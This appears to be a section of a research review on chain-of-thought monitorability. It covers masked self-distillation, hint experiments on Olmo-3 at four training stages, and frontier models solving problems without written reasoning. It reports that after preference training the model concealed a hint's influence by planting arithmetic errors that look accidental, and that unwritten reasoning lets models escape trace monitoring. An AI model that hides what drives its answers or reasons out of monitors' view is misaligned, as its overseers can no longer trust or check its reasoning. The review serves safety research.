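*Masked Self-Distillation* takes a different route to shorter reasoning. Kalwar and colleagues start with two copies of one model. The teacher copy stays frozen and writes a trace for each training question, and they keep only questions that it answers correctly. The student copy starts in no-think mode. It sees the question alone and writes a response $y$. At every position, the teacher also predicts the next token of the student's response, but with the first part of its own trace in view. Training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's by lowering

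$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,z_{\le k},y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, $x$ is the question, and $z_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the trace. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows quickly when the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher assigns low probability. The teacher continues as if the reasoning in $z_{\le k}$ were already done, so the student learns to skip it. When $z_{\le k}$ is the whole trace, the student should write only the solution.

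Unlike answer-only training, this method provides a training signal for every token the student writes. The table shows approximate results for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and on graph coloring, where the model must color the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same color.

| Model | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: tokens | Graph coloring: accuracy | Graph coloring: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
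| Original, no-think mode | 86% | 260 | 29% | 1,500 |
| Original, think mode (the teacher) | 94% | 2,300 | 92% | 6,000 |
| Student, 30% to 70% of the trace masked | – | – | 96% to 97% | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| Student, whole trace masked | 92% | 290 | 12% | 70 |

On GSM8K, the fully masked student scored within two points of its teacher while using about an eighth of the tokens. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern and reached 93%. Kalwar and colleagues describe this as moving the computation of the trace into the model's weights.

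The student was probably still writing out its working, but in the solution instead of the trace. Its responses averaged about 290 tokens, slightly more than the same model wrote in no-think mode before training, and a bare answer to a school mathematics problem takes only a few. The student lost the long search and checking that Qwen3 does in think mode, but easy problems seldom need it. Graph coloring is a better test of unwritten reasoning, because 70 tokens leave room for little more than the list of colors. The student did worse on that task than the original model in no-think mode.

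Something besides masking also shortened the responses. On mathematics, a student whose teacher was given none of the trace in advance wrote about as little as one whose teacher was given the trace with 70% of it masked. Kalwar and colleagues think the objective can lead to any response length to which the teacher assigns high probability, and that the length reached depends partly on chance.

The partly masked students gave the best results on graph coloring and answered better than their teacher, but they tend to write only the later part of the reasoning. Their traces may be sensible, but a reader can't see what the teacher would have worked out at the start.

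### Hints at four stages of training

Hint experiments show what models write when they don't need a trace to answer. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot described testing Olmo-3 at four stages of its training. The test used 100 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro that the version with only general training could answer correctly at least half the time. The hint was a block of data about each question that listed a wrong option as the answer. Each version answered every question 20 times. When a trace ended in the hinted option, Gemini-3-Flash judged whether the trace disclosed the hint's influence.

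| Stage | How often the model followed the hint | Traces that disclosed it, when followed |
|---|---|---|
| General training only | About 10% | Fewest of the four |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nearly twice as often, the highest rate | 57% |
| Preference training | Slightly less often | Under 50% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Least often | About the same as the stage before |

The first row is weak evidence about honesty. In 85% of the cases counted as concealment, the model rambled for thousands of words without mentioning the hint, and in most of the rest it gave the answer first or wrote no reasoning.

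After supervised fine-tuning, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the hinted answer was different, and gave the hinted answer anyway. Preference training, which raises the probability of responses that a judge prefers over others, made the model much less open about this. In 42% of the cases examined, it changed a constant or dropped a minus sign partway through the calculation to reach the hinted answer. A reader who checked the arithmetic could find the error, but would take it for an accident.

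The final stage, which used an outcome reward, hardly changed disclosure. This is similar to Anthropic's finding that the early gains from such training soon stopped. Dhoot's account of the follow rates is harder to accept in full. The rate nearly doubled from 10% in the first stage, and Dhoot describes both later declines as marginal, yet reports a final rate below 10%. The disclosure rates also come from a single family of models and one kind of hint.

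All of these hints were easy, since the model only had to copy a letter. In an earlier experiment, Dhoot tested eleven finished models on both simple hints and hints that take calculation to decode. The models readily followed the simple hints, but when using a hint required calculation, they wrote the calculation in their traces. This agrees with Emmons, Jenner and colleagues. It also fits Bürger and colleagues' levels, because decoding such a hint takes its own series of steps, while a patient's sex can influence a diagnosis at any point. Dhoot didn't give the harder hints to Olmo-3, expecting the early versions to be unable to use them, so it is unknown whether training stage matters for those hints.

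### Unwritten reasoning in frontier models

How much a model has to write depends on how much it can do without writing, and that ability has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents research in which the institute asked frontier models to solve mathematics problems without any written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models solved only problems estimated to take about six minutes or less.

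The improvement that OpenAI attributes to better general training correlates with perplexity. Base models with lower perplexity can do more without a written reasoning trace after fine-tuning. draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of a strong correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. A developer who fine-tunes a low-perplexity model gets this ability regardless of which tokens the loss mask covers.

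The architecture may matter as much. According to a press report that draganover cites, Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times. This loosens the limit on unwritten chains of reasoning, because a result from a high layer can return to a lower one without the model writing it down. If the report is right, part of the jump from six to 40 minutes comes from the change in architecture, and the star-graph results for standard transformers are a poor guide to Astra.

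Xu and colleagues considered it unlikely that the limit would vanish abruptly in the most capable models. AISI's result doesn't refute this, since minutes of human effort and steps in a chain measure different things. A person may spend most of 40 minutes looking for an idea that the model recalls at once, and the calculation that follows may be short. Testing Astra on star graphs would help distinguish recall from longer unwritten chains.

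For monitoring, though, the cause matters less than which tasks the model can do without writing. When Astra can solve a problem that way, the argument from necessity gives no reason to trust its trace. On an agent's task that takes a skilled person a day, the model probably still has to write down much of its reasoning, but a decision within that task may take only minutes of thought, and the model wouldn't have to write that part down.
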